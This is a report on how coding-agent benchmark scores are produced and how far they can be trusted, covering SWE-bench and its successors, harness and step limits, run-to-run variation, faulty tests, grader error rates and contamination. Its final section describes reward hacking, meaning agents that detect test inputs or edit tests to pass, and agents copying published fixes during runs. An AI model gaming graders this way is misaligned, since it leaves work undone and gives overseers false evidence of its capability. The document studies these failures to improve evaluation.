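# How to judge whether a language model can be relied on for coding and other multi-step work

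## What a benchmark score for a coding agent records

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a shell or file editor, reads the output, and keeps calling tools until it stops or hits a limit. Companies and individual programmers now use these agents for bug fixes, new features and other multi-step work. Model developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded the same way. The score is usually a percentage, and its meaning depends on how the evaluators produced it.

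In this report, an *agent* is any language model that works in such a loop, on code or anything else. The *harness*, which some authors call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start, and a *step* is one turn of the model within a run, usually ending in a tool call. The *grader* decides whether a run succeeded, and can be tests, a comparison of end states, a rubric, a person or another model.

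### One run, from issue to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects. One of them, django-9296, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent receives an issue, which is a bug report or request that somebody filed with the project. Here the request is to let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, Django's class for splitting long lists into pages, and get the pages one by one. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this task to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, using their own minimal harness, nano-agent.

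The harness first puts its instructions and the issue text in the model's context, the text the model works from, and opens a copy of the repository from before Django's developers made the change. The model writes some reasoning and ends its turn with a tool call, here a shell command that searches a directory of Django's source code. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context, which completes one step. In later steps, the agent reads the code the search found and writes the new method into the file. An agent can also run code as it works and correct errors when they occur.

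When the agent stops, its edits become a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. The grader applies the patch to the repository and runs tests that the agent had no access to. In this run, the agent had put the new method in the right place, the tests passed, and the task counted as solved. The grade did not depend on how the agent searched, how many steps it took, or how readable its code was.

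### Where the hidden tests come from

The project's own developers wrote the tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected them in bulk for *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each human fix and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

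Each task therefore comes with tests that fail on the old code and must pass once the issue is fixed. It also has tests that passed before and must keep passing, a median of 51 per task, to catch damage elsewhere in the code. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a patch that fixes half the bug, or fixes all of it but breaks one unrelated function, counts the same as no patch. The tests themselves are unsound for many tasks.

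Earlier benchmarks were much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a short description, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the body of the function, which is then run against an average of 7.7 tests. Codex, the OpenAI model presented in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. Running the code was an advance on the usual practice of comparing its text with a reference solution, since many different programs do the same thing. But HumanEval doesn't require the model to work in a repository, use tools or complete a task in several steps.

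An average SWE-bench task has an issue of 195 words and a codebase of 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changed about 33. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program picked the files for it, and 4.8% when it was given the files that the human fix had changed. In both cases the model wrote a single patch rather than working as an agent. Agents were later graded with the same kind of tasks and tests.

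In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because it had faulty tests and models had been trained on the solutions. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

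By late 2026 evaluators had moved to newer benchmarks. *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, combines FrontierCode (changes to open-source projects, marked on whether a maintainer would accept them), Terminal-Bench (work on the command line) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about how a codebase works). For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 new tasks and ran seven models on them in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 46.5% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%. The other three, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6, scored between 32% and 34%.

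### What the percentage belongs to

With one run per task and a grade of 0 or 1, the score is the share of tasks solved. With several runs, evaluators usually average the grades for each task and then average over the tasks, so every task counts equally.

A benchmark can also give partial credit. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each task has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, and a run earns the weights of the criteria it meets. A run that misses an essential criterion has its grade capped, for example at 0.60, and a run that violates a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests alone, gets 0. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 67.3% is therefore an average of these grades, and only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, a score of 67.3% would mean that about two runs in three had passed every test.

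The harness can matter as much as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, on the same 500 tasks with the same hidden tests in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding tasks, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The two models therefore look about equal in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 solves about twice as many tasks in nano-agent. The effect is not always so large. imec, a Belgian research centre, compared three harnesses with two models, and all of them resolved between 44% and 53% of the tasks. The harnesses differed by only two or three tasks, which suggests a small test set, but the result still shows that the Devstral-2 gap is not a general rule. The effect of a harness therefore has to be measured with the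 model in question.

A score can also depend on how many steps the agent is allowed. Vrdoljak and colleagues allowed 1,000. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 33, while Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, needed a median of 160 and took 128 or more in three quarters of its runs. A limit of 100 steps would have cut off at least three quarters of Claude Opus 5.5's runs but left most of GPT-6 Astra's unaffected. Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write before they act. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* therefore lists each setting separately and states, "Each public row is an agent variant, not a model."

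A score also depends on the machine on which the agent works. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* specifies 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes per task, with access to GitHub blocked. An agent that compiles a large project on a slower machine may run out of time, and one with open access to GitHub may find the original fix there.

Readers can compare two coding scores only if each is reported with all the items in the table. The table includes the values from ExpertCrowd-SWE and from Artificial Analysis's index.

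| What a claim must state | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and version | 100 tasks, 24 of them public | 322 tasks in three benchmarks, version 2.1 |
| Model and effort setting | Seven models, each at the platform's default high setting | A separate row for each setting |
| Harness and tools | One platform, with the tools native to each provider's models | Differs from row to row |
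| Network access | None | Open on FrontierCode |
| Limits | 1,000 steps, plus a cap on output tokens | A time limit for each task |
| Grader | Weighted criteria, almost all of them automatic checks | Tests, rubrics and model judges, depending on the benchmark |
| Runs per task | Five | Three |
| Runs that hit a limit | Left out and repeated | Zero for exceeding the time limit |

The last row is easy to overlook. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded 27 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 of Gemini 3.8 Flash that had reached a limit, which left Gemini with no valid run on one task. Scoring those runs as zero would have lowered both models' scores. Version numbers matter too, since the Coding Agent Index went through eight versions between May and November 2026.

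### Why two runs of the same agent differ

Even with every item in the table fixed, a second run can end differently from the first. The most obvious source of variation is sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder uses pseudo-random numbers to draw one. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the same random seed gives the same draw only if the model, context, decoder and arithmetic all stay the same, and customers of a commercial service do not control all of these.

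A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine with three digits would compute (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the batch size depends on the server's current workload. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Willison (2025) relays Thinking Machines Lab's argument that this varying load is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers.

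Processing a text in a batch can change a model's token scores slightly, which affects the output only where the top two tokens are almost level. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in batches of 32. Of 32,640 token choices, 62 (0.19%) changed, all where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone again. If changes at that rate fell independently, a 400-token answer would have a better than even chance of containing at least one, and an agent's run is usually far longer. The differences vanished at certain text lengths, so someone who runs only a quick check can wrongly conclude that the model's output is perfectly repeatable.

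Other parts of the serving software have similar effects. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) deals with caching, which means reusing earlier computations to save time, and cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Agents also have sources of variation that a chatbot without tools lacks and that a random seed does not control. A command may time out on a busy machine, a failed request may trigger a retry, or a web page may have changed since the last run.

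Small differences between runs grow because everything the model writes becomes part of the context for what it writes next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the Django task twice at temperature zero, which is supposed to make the output deterministic, and the two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The successful run then mentioned checking the Django source code, and its first command searched a whole directory. The other run mentioned searching for the Paginator class, and its first command searched a single file whose location it had assumed. That was the correct file, but the agent then inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. The same agent therefore passed and failed the same task at the same setting, although one pair of runs cannot prove that the change of wording caused the misplaced edit.

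Setting the temperature to zero mostly delays the point at which repeated runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 at the recommended temperature to 56 at zero. The model's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Capability and reliability

Because results vary between runs, two very different agents can have the same average score. Suppose two agents each average 50% over many runs of the same 100 tasks. Agent A solves each task in half of its runs, with no pattern to the failures. Agent B solves the same 50 tasks every time and never solves the other 50.

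Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. A is more capable because it can do all 100 tasks, while B can do only 50. Reliability is how dependably an agent does a task properly under the conditions of its use. B is far more reliable on its 50 tasks, because a user who has found out which ones they are can hand them over and expect them done, whereas A has an even chance of failing any task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise object that average success rates don't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. To tell A from B, an evaluator has to run each task more than once and record the results for each task separately.

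## Whether a passing grade means the work is right

Recording the result of every run helps only if the grades are right. A grader can reject correct work, for example because a test expects an error message with one particular wording, or accept incorrect work, usually because no test covers the faulty part. The *wrong rejection rate* is the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and the *wrong acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect runs that it accepts.

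If an agent does the work correctly in a share p of its runs, its score will on average be:

observed rate = p × (1 − wrong rejection rate) + (1 − p) × wrong acceptance rate

Suppose an agent is right in 80% of its runs, and the grader rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 15% of incorrect work. The correct runs add 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 to the score and the incorrect runs add 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the agent scores 75%, five points below its true rate. Of the runs that pass, 0.03 / 0.75 = 4% are wrong.

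The same grader overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. An agent that is right in 30% of its runs would score 37.5%, while a perfect agent would score 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction when the true success rate equals the wrong acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which here is 0.15 / 0.25 = 60%. At that rate, the score is accurate even though 12% of the grades are wrong, because the two kinds of error cancel. The grader also shrinks the gaps between agents, so true rates of 80% and 60% come out as 75% and 60%.

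An evaluator who knows both error rates can undo the bias, with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

p = (observed rate − wrong acceptance rate) / (1 − wrong rejection rate − wrong acceptance rate)

In the example this gives (0.75 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.80. Somebody has to estimate the error rates by checking a sample of runs by hand. With a sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs, the corrected figure would be uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, no matter how many runs the agent completes.

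### Tests that reject correct work

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests meant them to confirm their own fix, but other fixes can be just as good. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' version, some of them by changing a different part of the code. The paper calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if it meets the actual requirement.

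In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests were too strict because they enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

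One of the overly strict cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, to take account of type hints (notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds). The developers' fix happened to include a new function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name therefore fails before any test runs, and it has no way to learn the name from the issue.

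Tests sometimes check features that the task description doesn't mention. In a single pull request, the developers of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three separate issues with one function. The task description contains only the third, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. It did not examine the other 362.

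In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both answers were no. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. Correcting for those error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.23 − 0.04) / (0.89 − 0.04), or 22%. However, the known tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

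Many of the tasks that strong agents fail are flagged ones. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones. To find out how many of the failed patches on flagged tasks were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 of these patches, of which 61% passed. But looser tests also accept some wrong patches. When the model was made to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and several that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a case related to the reported one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches among the failures. Counting that 61% as solved would add between 7 and 12 percentage points to each of the 30 scores.

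### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, had similar faults. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its own repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation for that reason.

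By then the best score on the benchmark was 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must come from tasks that the auditors called broken. On the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, which raises that minimum to 14.4 points.

Part of that is because "broken" includes tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Even if the top model passed all of these tasks, that would leave about 4 or 5 points, which must come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. A model can pass such a task by guessing the unstated detail, inferring it from the surrounding code, or having seen the original fix in training.

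A team from Scale AI and Reflection AI then overhauled the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI auditors had flagged. Based on this work and a final review of the whole set, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. About half of these 480 tasks had problems with the grading software or the machine setup, such as a script that ran an entire repository's tests when only one part was relevant. Another 141 had tests that depended on something the instructions had left out.

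One of these came from vuls, a security scanner, and involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name could not be read, the agent's code was supposed to use the name of its folder instead. Agents returned "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent had solved this task until the engineers added a sentence saying that the ".app" ending should be removed. All five of the systems compared then solved it.

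Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so most of the apparent difficulty for the strongest agents had come from faulty tasks, although some repairs also made tasks easier by supplying information. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, because the engineers discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests but wrote almost no new tests for the rest.

### Tests that accept incorrect work

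One of the discarded tasks shows how weak tests can be. The task was to add a cache to flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, so that it could reuse stored results. The tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps throughout SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never reached. They then had the model write patches that were wrong but looked right, and added tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these patches (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

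In one task, Django must send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used a password made of letters. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text first, so they would fail if the password were configured as a number. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

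The 19.8% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, not the wrong acceptance rate in the formula, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. For the top agent, 16.6% of all its patches passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and another 21.2% had failed the original tests. If all of these patches were wrong, 16.6 of every 37.8 wrong patches passed the original tests, a wrong acceptance rate of 44%, or about three times the rate in the example above.

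The true figure is probably lower, because tests added later can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their own new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks encoded details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Some overly strict tests seem to have remained. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and concluded that 8 were correct. For 32 of the 55 patches in their final sample of wrong ones, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The same may be true of the numeric password, since Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue mentions only the environment variable.

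The two kinds of error partly cancel in the average score. Loosening the strict tests would raise a leading submission by up to 9 points at the median, and strengthening the weak ones lowers the leading agents by 14.6 points on average. A leaderboard score can therefore be more accurate than the individual grades behind it, but this doesn't help someone who receives a single patch.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

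Maintainers may reject a patch that resolves the issue if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them into the projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

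The reviewers did not know who had written each change. The changes included 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The reviewers approved only 68% of these, so even good work often fails a second review. To allow for this, the researchers divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would count as 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when the tests did, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to solve the problem. The maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 tasks. That is far fewer than Aggarwal and Hu's results would suggest, but the sample was small and not random, and older models' test failures may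 more often have reflected real errors.

The researchers do not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. A human contributor normally gets comments and revises the change, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. Better instructions about style might also have removed some of the objections. But the comparison shows that a 60% score does not mean a 60% chance that a change is ready to merge.

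### Designing a grader that can be checked

ExpertCrowd-SWE starts from the maintainer's question, "would you merge it?" The engineers who wrote it each contributed a change request for a codebase they knew, along with a reference solution and a grader. The median request is 148 words long, but the median solution changes 471 lines. The graders mostly test behaviour through the software's public interface, for example by storing a document and reading it back, so an agent can choose its own function names.

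Vrdoljak and colleagues add two rules to their weighted criteria. Failing an essential criterion, called a blocker, caps a run's grade, and failing a basic condition, called a gate, sets it to zero. A cap of 0.60 lowers a grade of 0.85 to 0.60 but leaves a grade of 0.45 unchanged. Caps lowered the grades of 7.8% of all runs, and gates set 2.3% to zero. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher.

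Before using a grader, the team tested it on work whose quality they already knew. It had to give the reference solution a score of exactly 1, and give 0 to both the untouched code and a change that only added a comment. On 35 tasks it also had to pass a valid solution that differed from the reference, which guards against wrong rejections. On 30 tasks it had to fail a patch that cheated, for instance by editing the tests or recognising the test inputs, and on 42 it had to give a low score to a patch that did little or nothing. These two checks guard against wrong acceptances.

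The same procedure would work for a company's own tasks, since it needs only a few extra patches per task. But 65 of the 100 tasks have no alternative solution among their controls, and a grader that accepts one or two alternatives may still reject a third. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan an independent audit but have not yet published their graders' error rates on real agent runs.

### Partial credit or pass and fail

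ExpertCrowd-SWE awards partial credit because its tasks are so hard that pass-or-fail grading is uninformative for weaker models. The four lowest-scoring models, from Gemini 3.8 Flash down to Grok 4.6, earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial-credit scores span about eight points, with Gemini clearly ahead of the other three.

Scoring an agent by the share of test cases it passes can give a very different impression from scoring it by the share of tasks it passes. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research tasks, reports both. Each agent's share of test cases passed was 21.7 to 35.9 points higher than its share of tasks passed, and runs that failed their task still passed 52% to 66% of its test cases on average. The gap tended to be larger for weaker agents, so scoring by test cases makes them look closer to the strong ones.

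*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, uses a model judge to check each run against a list of true-or-false criteria, and the run passes only if it meets all of them. If the judge cannot decide on a criterion, the run does not pass. Under this rule, a single grading mistake can reject a perfect run. If a task has ten criteria and the grader wrongly fails each of them 2% of the time, independently, it will reject about 18% of perfect runs. With partial credit, the same mistakes would lower a perfect run's score by an average of two points out of 100.

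Partial credit gives more information than the full-credit rate for comparing models or tracking progress on tasks that none of them can finish yet. However, it depends on weights that somebody chose, and half of a database migration may be worth less to its owner than none. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs the full-credit rate and a list of what full credit requires.

### Tests or model judges

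A model judge is a language model that grades an agent's work after reading it and, in some setups, running it. It can recognise a correct fix that uses an unexpected function name, and it can grade things that are hard to test, such as the clarity of an explanation. Well-built tests give the same result every time, and anyone can inspect the line that failed.

Models that review code make two kinds of error: they reject correct code and accept wrong code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on short programming problems such as those in HumanEval. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate instructions made this worse. Shen and colleagues tested newer models on harder cases. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 Django patches, 55 wrong and 35 correct, all of which had passed the original tests. The models could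 run the code and write their own tests. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any combination of model and effort. Across all settings, the models rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches (9%).

Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness with this kind of review step built in, though their results do little to support using it. The doubts about 32 of the 55 wrong patches also apply here, because a reviewer who accepts a patch that does everything the issue asks has not clearly made a mistake.

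Even an imperfect reviewer can be useful as a second check. For example, the grader from the beginning of this section could be followed by a reviewer that catches 55% of the wrong work the grader accepts and rejects 9% of the correct work it accepts. The share of wrong work among accepted runs would fall from 4% to 2%, but the share of correct work rejected would rise from 10% to 18%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a bad change is compared with having to repeat a run.

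Using a judge to compare two versions of an agent is riskier, because the judge's error rates can change with the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models grade patches from 35 public submissions on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared their verdicts with the test results. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted patches that had failed the tests. When Li used error rates measured on an older version to correct a newer version's score, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

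Li uses the original test results to decide whether a patch is correct. Strong agents' failures are concentrated on tasks with overly strict tests, so some of the acceptances counted as judge errors may have been right. No one has yet reviewed those patches by hand. Either way, the correction failed, so an evaluator cannot measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for the next model.

For work that can be executed, the better arrangement at present is to base most of the grade on tests and use models to find faults in them. Vrdoljak and colleagues give model judges 0.85% of the total weight in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Aggarwal and Hu's judges had an easier task than Li's because a benchmark's tests stay the same when a new agent is evaluated, and earlier human audits supplied known answers for checking the judges. When a model judge has to grade the work directly, people need to check a fresh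 sample of the current agent's runs, including some that the judge rejected.

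## Whether the score reflects memory or cheating

An agent can pass a benchmark task without the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. It may reproduce a published solution from its training data. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in that data is called *contamination*. The agent may also find the solution during the run, on the web or in a copy of the project's later history. Or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is called *reward hacking*, or cheating.

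A recalled or copied fix is usually correct, so better tests won't catch it. A reward hack, by contrast, leaves the work undone. Copying is visible in the log of a run, but recall often isn't, because the agent just writes the right code. CAISI, the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search its own logs and found cases of both "solution contamination" and "grader gaming". Many evaluators count both forbidden lookups and reward hacking as cheating, so a published cheating rate may include both.

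### When remembering or copying is legitimate

Some of what a model remembers is ordinary professional knowledge of the kind programmers also remember. The hidden tests for one Django task in SWE-bench Verified require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it had been given might be older. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes.

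Good Django programmers read the release notes, and a model that remembers them will write better code for websites built on Django. But the task was to make the change that the notes describe, so remembering them gave GPT-5.2 part of the answer. Its success is fair evidence that it can work with Django, but poor evidence that it could add a feature to a company's private software, because nobody has written release notes for that feature yet. Whether recall inflates a score depends on whether the same information would be available in the work that the score is supposed to predict.

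Looking up a published answer raises the same problem. *SWE-Bench Pro* includes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 solved it by finding the project's published fix and copying the files. No explicit rule forbade this, and reusing an existing fix is good engineering, so an owner with the same bug might be delighted. But the result doesn't show whether the agent could fix a bug that has no published fix.

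### How OpenAI tested for contamination

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. It then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the model to reproduce anything it had memorized about the task. GPT-5 could change its questions, the model's instructions and the opening words of the model's answer, depending on what had worked so far.

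After every turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 had access to the solution, it could have revealed it in its questions. A second judge therefore checked each case rated "strong" for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

All three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the description and the new pattern for checking usernames. Given a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password. A competent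 programmer could have guessed the username check from the hint, but the addition of the password check suggests memory.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it cannot show how many points of a score come from recall. A model that can recite a fix when questioned might also have been able to work it out without remembering it, in which case recall adds nothing to its score. And 15 turns of questioning may miss something the model would remember and use when given the code. The 31 surprising successes amount to 6.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Recall may account for fewer points than that, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or for more, because it may have recalled solutions to other tasks that nobody considered impossible.

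Measuring directly how much memory raises a score would require training the same model again without the benchmark's solutions and comparing the two scores. Researchers have instead compared familiar tasks with less familiar ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. According to a summary by the website theorydelta, another paper found that models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks built from Python projects. They were also six times better on SWE-bench Verified at naming the file to edit without seeing the code.

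Both comparisons suggest recall, but neither rules out other explanations. Problems that appear all over the web may also be easier, and two benchmarks can differ in difficulty for many reasons. The drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, which theorydelta treats as evidence of contamination, could also have other causes, since SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and many of its tasks were broken.

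Model developers know about this problem. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI included a note about "evidence of memorization" beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and that Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that its own screening had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. A buyer can learn from such notes that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

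### Keeping the answers away from the agent

Evaluators can use tasks that are newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, records when each problem was published, so evaluators can pick those that appeared after the training data ends. The next model may have trained on these problems, however, and if evaluators switch to newer ones, they can no longer compare the two models on identical tasks. Evaluators also need to know when the training data ends, and an agent with web access may still find the solutions.

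Private tasks stay useful longer, but outsiders can't inspect them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check what the tasks were or whether the tests were sound. That is a serious drawback, given the faults that auditors found in both public benchmarks. Evaluators also have to send their private tasks to somebody else's servers whenever the model runs there. For this reason METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it needs a hosting company that retains no data before it can test an openly available model.

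When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers for testing models. A newly written task has no published fix to recall or copy, and its author can make sure the description and tests match. However, writing tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, and once published, they can end up in training data. Authors can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers filter the files out of their training data, but this works only if the developers use it.

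Sealing the repository removes the project's later history and blocks network access, so a model can't look up the solution, though it may still remember it from training. Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A sealed environment is also less realistic, since programmers normally consult documentation and download packages.

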